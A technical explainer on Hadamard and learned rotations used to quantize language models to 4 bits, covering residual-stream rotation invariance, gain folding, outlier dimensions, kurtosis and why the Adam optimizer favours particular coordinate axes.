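# Hadamard and learned rotations in language-model quantization, and what they do to the residual-stream basis

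## Background: the residual stream, low-bit numbers and orthogonal matrices

Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers, and often multiplying them too, with fewer bits than were used in training. Large language models usually come in 16-bit numbers, and much of the work on compressing them aims for 4 bits, mostly to save memory. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) puts the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 at 326 gigabytes in 16-bit form, more than any single graphics processor could hold at the time. At 4 bits they would take about a quarter of that.

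Language models produce internal vectors in which a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, and 4-bit formats represent such vectors poorly. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) and *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) address this with rotations, multiplying the weight matrices by orthogonal matrices before any rounding to spread the large values over all the coordinates. Before rounding, the rotated model computes the same function as the original, but its internal vectors are expressed in new coordinates, so anyone who studies the model by looking at those vectors will find different numbers.

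### One token's path through a transformer

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The usual design is the decoder-only transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it with row vectors, so the product of a vector x and a matrix W is written xW.

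The path starts at the embedding matrix W_E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the token's row, a vector of d numbers (4096 in many models of 7 or 8 billion parameters). This vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector that each token carries through the network. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). Each block computes an update and adds it to the stream:

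x_mid = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))

x_next = x_mid + MLP(RMSNorm(x_mid))

The first formula omits the vectors of earlier tokens, which the attention block also needs. The stream changes only through these additions, so its final state is the sum of the embedding and every block's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which popularized this view of transformers, that this is unusual, because most other architectures apply a nonlinear function to the running vector itself.

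RMSNorm is a normalization step that brings a vector to a standard size before a block uses it. "Pre-norm" means that the step comes before the block and not after. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, define it as

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and g is the gain, a vector of d learned scales. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Zhang and Sennrich dropped that step and found comparable results with 7% to 64% less running time, depending on the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use RMSNorm. Rotating x leaves RMS(x) unchanged because RMS(x) depends only on the length of x, but the gain scales each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice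 of coordinates.

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value, typically of 64 or 128 numbers each. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key, divided by the square root of the head's width, gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, and its output matrix W_O maps the result back to d coordinates. Many models also encode each token's position by rotating the queries and keys by position-dependent angles after the projection and before the dot product. During generation, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

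The MLP in most current models is a gated one. It multiplies the normalized vector by two matrices, W_gate and W_up, applies a nonlinear function σ to each coordinate of the first product, multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate, and maps the outcome back to d coordinates:

MLP(x) = (σ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

After the last layer, the vector passes through one more RMSNorm, and the unembedding matrix W_U maps it to one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

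Every weight matrix in the model connects to the residual stream at either its input or its output, and that side determines how a rotation is applied to the matrix.

| Part of the model | Reads from the residual stream | Writes to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | W_E |
| Attention | W_Q, W_K, W_V | W_O |
| MLP | W_gate, W_up | W_down |
| Unembedding | W_U | |

### Rounding to four bits

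The simplest way to quantize a list of numbers is symmetric round-to-nearest. Liu and colleagues give the general formula. With N bits, the scale is

s = max|x_i| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

and each x_i becomes the integer nearest to x_i / s. To recover an approximate value, the software multiplies the integer by s again. For N = 4 the divisor is 7, so there are seven steps above zero, seven below, and zero itself. (Four bits could encode a sixteenth value, which the symmetric scheme leaves unused.) In the vector (14, 0.8, −0.6, 0.4) the value 14 sets the step at 2, and the other three coordinates all round to 0.

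One could set the range below the largest values, which would then come out too small. Ashkboos and colleagues do this mildly, setting the range for activations (the vectors that pass through the network as it runs) to 0.9 times the maximum. There is little room for this, though. Xi, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* that transformers tend to store information in those extreme values, so cutting them off seriously harms accuracy.

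How much damage a large value does depends on which other numbers share its scale. The usual arrangement is one scale for each token's activation vector ("per-token") and one for each column of a weight matrix ("per-channel"). The reason lies in how matrix multiplication works. Write X for the activations, with one row per token. The entry of XW for token i and column j is a sum over k of x_ik · w_kj. If token i has scale s_i and column j has scale t_j, this is approximately

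s_i · t_j · Σ_k (q_ik · p_kj)

where the q and p are small integers. The hardware does the whole sum in integers and applies the two scales once, at the end. A separate scale for each coordinate k of the activations would dispose of the problem above, since the 14 would no longer set the step for its neighbours. But that scale would sit inside the sum, where it cannot be factored out. Liu and colleagues note that most hardware does not support such scales for activations, and this is a large part of the case for rotating instead.

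The label W4A4KV4 means 4 bits for the weights, 4 for the activations and 4 for the KV cache. Liu and colleagues write 4-8-16 in their tables for 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 16-bit cache, and *ReSpinQuant* (2026) includes results at W3A3. Quantizing only the weights is easier. A model with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations saves memory, but it has to convert the weights back before it multiplies, so the arithmetic is no faster. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Ashkboos and colleagues processed prompts up to 3.33 times faster on a single block of Meta's Llama-2-70B. Their "A4" covers only the vectors that enter a matrix multiplication. The residual stream itself stays at 16 bits, and they list quantizing it as future work.

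Round-to-nearest rounds each weight independently. GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, quantizes one layer at a time and aims to minimize the squared change in the layer's outputs on a small sample of text. It rounds the layer's weights in a fixed order, adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far.

The standard measure of the damage is perplexity. Take a test text of n tokens and let p_i be the probability that the model gave to the i-th token on the basis of the tokens before it. Then

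perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_n) / n)

A model that spread its probability evenly over k tokens at every step would have a perplexity of k, so lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 at 16 bits on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With rotation and plain rounding to nearest, Ashkboos and colleagues got 5.50 at 8 bits and 8.37 at 4 bits. Using GPTQ for the weights lowered the 4-bit figure to 6.10, and also giving every group of 128 numbers its own scale lowered it to 5.93. For SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without rotating them, they quote 83.12 at 4 bits.

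Small differences in perplexity can accompany larger differences in task accuracy. When perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.10, average accuracy on six question-answering and text-completion tasks fell from 69.8% to 65.6%. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare model families, because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. In the tables of Liu and colleagues, the unquantized Llama-3-8B has a worse perplexity than Llama-2-7B (6.1 against 5.5) but a better average on reasoning tasks (69.6 against 66.9).

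### Orthogonal and Hadamard matrices

A square matrix R is orthogonal if RRᵀ = I, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R and I the identity matrix. Multiplying by Rᵀ therefore undoes multiplying by R. It follows in one line that an orthogonal matrix preserves length:

|xR|² = (xR)(xR)ᵀ = xRRᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ = |x|²

The same line with two different vectors shows that dot products stay the same, and with them angles. A small example is the matrix

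```
H2 = 1/√2 · [ 1   1 ]
            [ 1  −1 ]
```

which takes (3, 4) to (7, −1)/√2, or about (4.95, −0.71). The squares of the old coordinates sum to 9 + 16 = 25 and those of the new ones to 24.5 + 0.5 = 25, so the length is 5 both times. Strictly speaking H2 is a reflection, since it reverses orientation, but the quantization literature calls every orthogonal matrix a rotation.

H2 is also the smallest interesting Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. Four copies of it, one with its signs reversed, make the next one:

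```
H4 = 1/√2 · [ H2   H2 ]  =  1/2 · [ 1   1   1   1 ]
            [ H2  −H2 ]           [ 1  −1   1  −1 ]
                                  [ 1   1  −1  −1 ]
                                  [ 1  −1  −1   1 ]
```

Repeating the step gives matrices of size 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and every larger power of two. For other widths, Ashkboos and colleagues combine one of these matrices with a known smaller Hadamard matrix, if one exists. In a d by d Hadamard matrix, each entry is 1/√d or −1/√d. Mathematicians usually use entries of 1 and −1 instead, and papers on quantization do not always distinguish the two versions carefully (a footnote in *SpinQuant* has ±√n where it should have ±1/√n).

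These matrices are useful for rounding because every output coordinate draws equally on every input coordinate. Xi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a vector with a single nonzero coordinate turns into one whose coordinates all have the same size. The earlier vector, (14, 0.8, −0.6, 0.4), is close to that case, and H4 takes it to (7.3, 6.1, 7.5, 7.1). The step is now 7.5/7, about 1.07, and the four coordinates round to 7, 6, 7 and 7 steps. Multiplying by H4 again, which is its own inverse, gives roughly (14.46, 0.54, −0.54, 0.54). The large value is a little off, but the small ones are recovered with the right signs and roughly the right sizes. The total squared error falls from 1.16 to 0.31.

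H4 can also create the kind of spike that it removed in the first example. It takes the flat vector (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0, 0). Flipping the signs of the coordinates at random before applying the matrix makes this very unlikely in a vector with thousands of coordinates. A Hadamard matrix combined with random sign flips is called a randomized Hadamard matrix.

The regular pattern of signs also makes multiplying by a Hadamard matrix fast. Multiplying a vector by an arbitrary d by d matrix takes d² multiplications, or about 16.8 million for d = 4096. The fast Hadamard transform makes log₂ d passes over the vector without ever forming the matrix. Each pass replaces pairs of coordinates (a, b) with (a + b, a − b), and there is one rescaling at the end. This takes d log₂ d additions and subtractions, or 49,152 for d = 4096. The saving matters only where a model has to rotate vectors while it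 runs, because a rotation already multiplied into the stored weights adds no computation at run time.

Most of these rotations are of that stored kind. The most far-reaching replaces every residual vector x by x' = xR1, using one orthogonal matrix R1 for the whole network. In 2021, in work unrelated to quantization, Elhage and colleagues noted that rotating all the matrices that interact with the residual stream would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. They concluded that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that differs from any other. On that view, a rotation destroys nothing, because the individual coordinates never meant anything. Yet engineers rotate models because a few coordinates do stand out from the rest, and after the rotation they no longer do.

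## Why a transformer's residual stream can be rotated freely

Elhage and colleagues mentioned the symmetry in passing in 2021. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues stated it exactly and proved it in *SliceGPT* (2024), calling it computational invariance. They wanted to make models smaller by deleting coordinates. Later that year, *QuaRot* applied the theorem to quantization.

### The rotated model, matrix by matrix

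A pre-norm model with RMSNorm can be rotated by any orthogonal d by d matrix R1. Let diag(g) be the diagonal matrix with the gain g on its diagonal, so that g ⊙ x = x diag(g). The rotated model has the following weights, where g is the gain of the normalization layer just before each matrix.

| Original matrix | Rotated matrix |
|---|---|
| W_E | W_E R1 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate, W_up (reading) | R1ᵀ diag(g) W |
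| W_O, W_down (writing) | W R1 |
| W_U | R1ᵀ diag(g) W_U |

Every normalization gain becomes 1. If the model has biases, those in matrices that read from the residual stream don't change, and a bias b in a matrix that writes to it becomes bR1.

The new key matrix, for instance, is

W_K' = R1ᵀ diag(g) W_K

which is also the form that Ashkboos and colleagues give in *QuaRot*. The order of the factors matters. With row vectors the leftmost factor acts first, so R1ᵀ returns the vector to the old coordinates, the gain then scales those coordinates, and W_K does its usual work. The product is a single matrix of the same shape as W_K and simply takes its place.

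To show that the rotated model has x' = xR1 wherever the original model has x in its residual stream, we follow one token through the network. The relation holds at the start because each row of W_E R1 is the original embedding row times R1.

Next comes the normalization. Write N(x) = x / RMS(x) for RMSNorm without its gain. A rotation preserves length, so RMS(xR1) = RMS(x), and therefore

N(xR1) = xR1 / RMS(xR1) = (x / RMS(x)) R1 = N(x) R1

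Implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) includes this constant in its derivation, which still holds because the constant is added to the squared length, and rotation doesn't change the squared length.

The block then reads from the stream. For the keys,

N(xR1) · R1ᵀ diag(g) W_K = N(x) R1R1ᵀ diag(g) W_K = N(x) diag(g) W_K = RMSNorm(x) W_K

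so the rotated model computes the same key as the original, number for number. The same cancellation works for the queries, the values and the two products in the MLP. Everything that happens inside the block (position encoding, softmax, nonlinearity) therefore operates on unchanged numbers.

Finally the block writes. If h is the vector that reaches W_O, the original model adds hW_O to the stream and the rotated model adds hW_O R1, which gives

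xR1 + hW_O R1 = (x + hW_O) R1

If the claim holds before the block, it also holds after it, so it holds through the last layer. The unembedding matrix then cancels R1, as the other reading matrices do, so the next-token scores are unchanged.

The normalization step requires only that R1 preserve length, which is why R1 has to be orthogonal. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) describe the freedom more broadly, as covering any full-rank linear transformation. That is true of the reads and writes alone, since any invertible matrix cancels against its inverse. But a general matrix stretches some vectors more than others, which changes the result of dividing by RMS(x).

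### Why the gains have to move first

Suppose someone rotates the model but leaves g in the normalization layer. Take x = (3, 4) and g = (2, 1). The original model normalizes x to (0.85, 1.13) and scales the result to (1.70, 1.13). With R1 = H2, the stream is (4.95, −0.71), which normalizes to (1.4, −0.2). The gain doubles the first rotated coordinate and gives (2.8, −0.2). Rotating this back gives (1.84, 2.12), whose second coordinate is almost twice the correct value of 1.13.

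To give the correct output without folding, the normalization layer would have to multiply by R1ᵀ diag(g) R1. For most rotations this is a full d by d matrix, but the layer stores only d numbers. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which orthogonal matrices keep this product diagonal in every layer. If no two coordinates have equal gains in every layer, only signed permutations do, which reorder the coordinates and flip their signs but never mix them. In five small public checkpoints, including Llama-3.2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, Sweeney found ties involving up to 345 coordinates in single layers, but no pair of coordinates with equal gains in every layer.

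A signed permutation does not help quantization, because it leaves the largest absolute value in a vector unchanged. Folding the gains allows any rotation. For d = 4096, the rotations form a continuous family with d(d − 1)/2, or about 8.4 million, free parameters.

The rotation symmetry is exact once the normalization gains are folded into the matrices that read from the residual stream. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) treats the symmetry of real transformers as approximate because it describes models whose gains stay in place, where the error depends on how much the gains vary.

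### LayerNorm and tied embeddings

In older models the mean subtraction of LayerNorm stands in the way as well. In the notation above, with an offset b that LayerNorm also learns,

LayerNorm(x) = N(xM) diag(g) + b, where M = I − (1/d) 11ᵀ

and 1 is a column of d ones. The matrix M removes the part of x that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation moves that direction somewhere else, but the layer would go on subtracting along the old one.

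*SliceGPT* solves this by subtracting the mean earlier. Multiplying W_E and every writing matrix and bias by M on the output side keeps the mean of the stream at zero, so LayerNorm has no mean to subtract and reduces to RMSNorm. The offset b, multiplied by the next reading matrix W, becomes an ordinary bias, bW. Ashkboos and colleagues converted OPT, an older family of models from Meta, this way. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same rewriting to study paths between trained networks. Unlike a rotation, this step discards the mean of each residual vector. The outputs do not change, because LayerNorm in the original model already removed that mean before each block.

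*ARO*, a paper on training methods by Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), measured the effect of rotating a LayerNorm model without this step, using a randomly initialized transformer of about a million parameters. The largest KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after rotation was very small, compared with essentially zero for RMSNorm. The paper lists LayerNorm with all gains equal to 1 among the exact cases, which is slightly overstated because the mean subtraction is still there. The shift could be larger in a trained model, since nothing guarantees that its residual vectors have means as small as those in a randomly initialized model.

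Tied embeddings are a more practical complication. Many smaller models save memory by using one matrix for both ends, so that W_U = W_Eᵀ. Rotation alone would respect this, because R1ᵀ W_Eᵀ is the transpose of W_E R1. The final gain spoils it:

W_U' = R1ᵀ diag(g) W_Eᵀ, whereas (W_E')ᵀ = R1ᵀ W_Eᵀ

*SliceGPT* folds the gain of the last normalization layer into the output head but not into the embedding, because no normalization layer precedes the embedding. The two matrices then differ, so the checkpoint has to store both. Qwen2.5-0.5B is a tied model, meaning that it originally uses one matrix for both. Han gives its width as 896 and its vocabulary as 151,936 tokens, so the second matrix adds about 136 million parameters to a model of roughly half a billion.

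### One rotation for the whole network

The addition in the last step of the proof works only if x and the block's output are in the same coordinates. Each block adds to the vector it received, so a rotation chosen for the embedding carries through to the last layer. *ConQuR* (2026), a rotation method, gives the same reason for using a single R1 everywhere. When Gong and colleagues gave each matrix in their small transformer its own random rotation, the predictions shifted significantly.

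Blocks can use different rotations if the skip connection converts between them. Suppose one block works in coordinates rotated by R_a and the next in coordinates rotated by R_b. The skip connection, which carries the stream past the block, then has to multiply the stream by R_aᵀ R_b. No neighbouring weight matrix can absorb this matrix, so the model has to do the extra multiplication for every token.

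In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues use a different rotation at each block because the signals at different blocks did not line up, and this adds matrix multiplications to the residual connections. They run sample text through the model, choose each rotation by principal component analysis to collect as much of the signal as possible in the first few coordinates, and then delete the last ones. (Quantization methods use the same theorem to spread the signal evenly instead.) Before any deletion, the added matrices in Llama-2-7B would be 64 matrices of size 4096 by 4096, requiring about 1.1 billion multiplications per token in a model of about 7 billion parameters. Deletion shrinks these matrices along with the rest, and the sliced models ran faster overall. Deleting a quarter of the coordinates raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.47 to 7.24, an increase caused by the deletion and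 not by the rotations.

### Neurons and position encodings

R1 acts on the residual stream between blocks. There is much less freedom inside a block, and *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) examines the places where it might exist.

The vector inside the MLP, after W_gate and W_up and before W_down, has one coordinate per neuron. The nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately, while a rotation mixes them, so σ(vR) is generally different from σ(v)R. For example, the older function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For v = (1, −1), applying ReLU and then H2 gives (0.71, 0.71), while applying H2 and then ReLU gives (0, 1.41). The gated product has the same problem, since multiplying two rotated vectors coordinate by coordinate does not give the rotated product. Reordering the neurons preserves the MLP's output, as does scaling a column of W_up and undoing it in the matching row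 of W_down, but mixing neurons generally does not. To give W_down rotated inputs, a quantization scheme can fuse the inverse rotation into W_down but must perform the rotation itself at run time, as SpinQuant does with R4.

Values are easier to rotate because attention only takes weighted sums of them. A rotation of the values therefore carries through to W_O, where its transpose cancels it. Each key-value head can have its own rotation of this kind (R2), which adds no computation at run time.

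Queries and keys would have more freedom still if it were not for the position encoding. The model uses them only through their dot product, and without position encoding, as *FPTQuant* (2025) notes, one could multiply the keys of a head by any invertible matrix and compensate in the queries. Most current models, however, use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle equal to the token's position times a frequency that belongs to the pair. Let Θ_m be the resulting matrix for position m. The score for a query q at position m and a key k at position n is then, apart from the usual scaling,

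qΘ_m (kΘ_n)ᵀ

A rotation R can be fused into both W_Q and W_K only if it commutes with the position encoding, RΘ_m = Θ_m R, at every position m. Rotations within the same plane commute because their angles add, but a rotation that mixes two pairs of coordinates does not commute with the encoding, which turns the pairs at different speeds. R therefore has only one free angle per pair. A head of width 128 has 64 such angles, compared with 8,128 free parameters for a full rotation. Bento and Seabra judge 64 too few to suppress outliers and do not use this restricted rotation. FPTQuant gains slightly more freedom by also scaling each pair in the keys and undoing the scaling in the queries.

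In some recent models, even the 64 angles can't be chosen freely, because the model normalizes each query and key, with a learned gain, before the position encoding. *WUSH-KV* (2026) shows that with typical gains, the only transformations that can still be fused are sign flips of whole pairs, which leave every magnitude unchanged. A few more could be fused if the gains were allowed to change. Methods for spreading out the magnitudes in the keys therefore rotate queries and keys after the position encoding, while the model runs (R3).

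None of this restricts R1, which has already cancelled by the time the queries, keys and neurons exist.

### Numerical checks

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round. The most direct test on a trained language model is the one by Elhage and colleagues from 2023. They took a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1280 coordinates, generated a random orthogonal matrix, and multiplied it or its transpose into every matrix that touches the stream. The unrotated model had a test loss of about 3.02 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. The rotations made it worse on average, but by "absolutely tiny" amounts, well below the differences between training runs with different random seeds. The model had a modified normalization layer with no mean subtraction and a single scale for all coordinates. A single number commutes with any rotation, so there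 were no gains to fold and the test did not cover that step. (They ran it to find out whether rounding errors explain why some coordinates have such large values, and went on to train models with rotations built in.)

Han reports a test on a two-layer network with 16 hidden units, trained to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. A compensated rotation changed the outputs by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is agreement to machine precision, while an uncompensated one changed them by up to 25.5. The network has no normalization or skip connections, so the test confirms that R cancels against Rᵀ but provides little other evidence about transformers.

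Sweeney tested permutations and sign flips on seven architectures, including larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The scores moved by at most 1.28 × 10⁻⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 105.8 when Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, where LayerNorm makes such flips change the output. But permutations and sign flips don't mix coordinates, so they cause hardly any rounding. Bento and Seabra used dense rotations, of the values and of the MLP's inner vector. Without quantization, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 4.08 with and without these rotations, measured on a single passage of 2048 tokens.

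The rotation matrix also has to be accurate. Bento and Seabra compute their rotations in 32-bit arithmetic to keep them orthogonal, but *SliceGPT* needed higher precision. With a fifth of its coordinates deleted, Llama-2-70B had a perplexity of 5.82 when the eigenvectors used for the rotations were computed in 32 bits, and 4.46 when they were computed in 64 bits. Some of that gap may come from choosing worse directions to delete rather than from a loss of orthogonality.

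These checks do not include a dense R1 in a large trained model with folded gains, the case that matters most for quantization. *QuaRot* gives indirect evidence that the rotation does little damage in that case, because fully rotating Llama-2-7B and then rounding it to 8 bits barely raised its perplexity.

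## Outlier dimensions and the privileged basis

Because of the rotation symmetry, we would expect a trained model's features (the directions that carry particular pieces of information) to lie at arbitrary angles to the axes. A feature in a random direction contributes only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, or about 3% for d = 1280.

In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues described "emergent outliers" in large transformers, which are residual-stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Quantizing these values to low precision made performance collapse, as Dong, Fan and colleagues recount in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), so Dettmers and colleagues kept them at 16 bits.

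This led Elhage and colleagues to ask in 2023 what the outliers represent and why they line up with the coordinate axes. The alignment is puzzling because a model might well need a few directions with very large values, but the symmetry gives no reason for those directions to be the axes. The alignment also causes most of the problem for quantization, because large values along a slanted direction would already be spread over all the coordinates.

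### The kurtosis test

Counting large values requires a cutoff, and any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues therefore also measured kurtosis, treating the d coordinates of one token's residual vector as d samples. If μ is the mean of the coordinates and σ their standard deviation,

kurtosis(x) = (1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to extreme values. A vector of equally many 1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, and samples from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. If 1279 coordinates are 1 or −1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 73. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate has a kurtosis near d, the maximum. Because this maximum grows with width, kurtosis is hard to compare across models of different widths. Some papers subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.

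In a model without a privileged basis, the coordinates of a residual vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution. A random direction can be drawn by taking d independent numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector to length one, so the coordinates of a feature in a random direction behave like normal samples. A residual vector is a sum of such features, each multiplied by its current strength, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal. For a single random direction, the mean fourth power of a coordinate is 3/(d(d + 2)), so the kurtosis is 3d/(d + 2) on average if one neglects the small mean of the coordinates. For d = 1280 this is 2.995.

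A random rotation turns any fixed vector into a randomly directed one, so the result should be close to 3 after such a rotation whatever the model was like before. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this on their own model, whose kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 in the rotated ones. (This also makes kurtosis useful for recognizing a rotated checkpoint.)

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that it isn't. If every coordinate held its own feature and the strengths of these features happened to follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues think this unlikely, because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning zero for most tokens, and sparse features along the axes would raise the kurtosis. They also take the mean over many tokens, so a few tokens with enormous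 spikes can raise the figure by themselves.

### Anthropic's experiments of 2023

Elhage and colleagues looked for outliers in the 200-million-parameter model design from their rotation test. They defined an outlier as any value above 6 in absolute value, and counted the dimensions that produced at least one in a batch of 128 sequences of 1024 tokens. The outliers grew with depth in the model, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1280.

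LayerNorm's dependence on the axes does not seem to explain the outliers. The model with a single normalization scale, which was also used for the rotation test, performed as well as the baseline and had much the same outliers, with slightly heavier tails if anything.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of floating-point numbers. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits of the small ones, so training might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. Rotating the trained model had already shown that this loss of precision hardly matters when the model runs. It could still matter for the gradients during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks.

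The "shared rotation" model applies one matrix R whenever a block reads from the stream and its transpose Rᵀ whenever a block writes to it. If y is the vector the blocks work with, the stream holds yRᵀ. In exact arithmetic this is the ordinary model with its stream stored in different coordinates, so only rounding could make it train differently. It trained as well as the baseline. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, while y had tails about as heavy as the baseline's. The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weight matrices, regardless of which coordinates the stream is stored in.

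In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own random rotation, so no two layers share a set of axes. This model also matched the baseline's loss, and its stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the rotated vectors that entered the MLPs had only small tails, mostly in early layers. Apparently a single layer can do little to create outliers by itself, and pronounced outliers appear only when all the layers share the same axes.

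Neither model lost performance, so axis-aligned outliers look like a side effect of training that the model can do without. The remaining suspected cause was the optimizer, Adam. Elhage and colleagues called it the strongest basis-dependent operation they knew of, but did not claim to have proved its role.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of the gradient g from the weights w. Adam also adjusts the step size separately for every weight. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, write it as follows for the weight w_i:

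m_i ← β₁ m_i + (1 − β₁) g_i

v_i ← β₂ v_i + (1 − β₂) g_i²

w_i ← w_i − η m_i / √(v_i + ε)

Here m_i is a running average of the gradient, and v_i is a running average of its square. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how fast old values fade, η is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant.

Now imagine training in rotated coordinates, w' = wR, and rotating the result back at the end. The gradient rotates along with the weights, g' = gR, so an SGD step gives

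w' − ηg' = (w − ηg)R

which is the original step, rotated. SGD is said to be equivariant to rotations, and the detour makes no difference.

Adam's updates depend on the choice of basis. On the first step, starting from zero averages, m_i/√v_i has the same absolute value for every weight, so Adam moves every weight equally far and uses only the sign of each gradient component. A gradient of (3, 4) leads to a step proportional to (1, 1), which changes both weights equally. In coordinates rotated by H2, the same gradient is (4.95, −0.71) and the step is proportional to (1, −1). Rotating that step back gives (0, 1.41), which changes only the second weight.

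The squaring causes this. If a rotated coordinate is (a + b)/√2, its square is (a² + b²)/2 + ab. Adam keeps averages of a² and b², and the average of ab can't be computed from them. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs never require ab. A reordering moves the squares to new places, and a sign flip leaves them alone, as Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. Adam is therefore equivariant to signed permutations but not to general rotations. (Sweeney arrived at the same group of matrices when asking which rotations a model tolerates with its gains left in place.)

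Singh also measured the effect inside attention heads by training pairs of transformers that initially differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys, which cancels in the attention scores. The two models in a pair were indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, by a gap four orders of magnitude larger than that between models that initially differed by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56% in relative terms. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) give a smaller example in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* With a two-layer classifier, rotating the data by π/32, less than six degrees, changed Adam's decision boundary from a curve to a straight line that was worse than the boundary from gradient descent.

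Large rotations also slow Adam down. When Xie and colleagues rotated the loss function of GPT-2, Adam converged much more slowly and fell behind a variant of SGD with one adaptive step size for all weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) reports a 16% slowdown for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 when one random rotation mixed all the weights. Rotations that mixed only weights leading into the same output neuron did not slow training. Rotations that mixed only weights coming from the same input neuron were somewhat worse. Choosing the rotation from the singular vectors of the gradient made training faster than with no rotation.

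It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with the models of Elhage and colleagues, which trained normally. In every matrix that reads from the residual stream, rotating the stream mixes weights only within each output neuron, which is harmless. In the matrices that write to the stream, the mixing is of the somewhat harmful kind. But the rotation never mixes different neurons or different layers, and those broader rotations harmed training the most in the experiments of Maes and colleagues. Much of what Adam gains from the standard axes probably has little to do with the axes of the residual stream.

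### Does Adam cause the outliers?

If the architecture, optimizer and initialization all treat every direction alike, an axis can stand out only by chance. This equivariance argument shows that axes can come to matter when one of the three favors some directions, but a training experiment is needed to show that Adam causes a few coordinates to grow.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with several optimizers. The kurtosis of the residual vectors was 140 with Adam, about 3 with SGD, and 70 with RMSProp, which keeps an average of the squared gradients but not of the gradients themselves. They also confirmed that outliers persist with a single normalization scale and in models without biases.

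SGD converged most slowly in this comparison and ended with the worst perplexity, so its model may have lacked outliers because it had learned less. A transformer with only 12 million parameters, trained on synthetic children's stories, was small enough to train using SGD with momentum until it reached the same loss as with Adam, though SGD took about 16 times as many steps. The excess kurtosis stayed near 0 with SGD and rose above 100 with Adam.

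OrthoAdam, an optimizer designed by Kaul and colleagues, provides a second answer to the objection. It transforms the gradients with orthogonal matrices and keeps Adam's running averages in the transformed coordinates. The step sizes remain adaptive, but their axes no longer coincide with those of the weights. Together with a changed softmax, this reduced the kurtosis from 1657 to 3.1, and Kaul and colleagues report no loss in model quality. The increase in perplexity from simple 4-bit rounding of the weights fell from 3565 to 0.3. This experiment isolates the cause better than the others because it changes the axes and little else about the optimizer.

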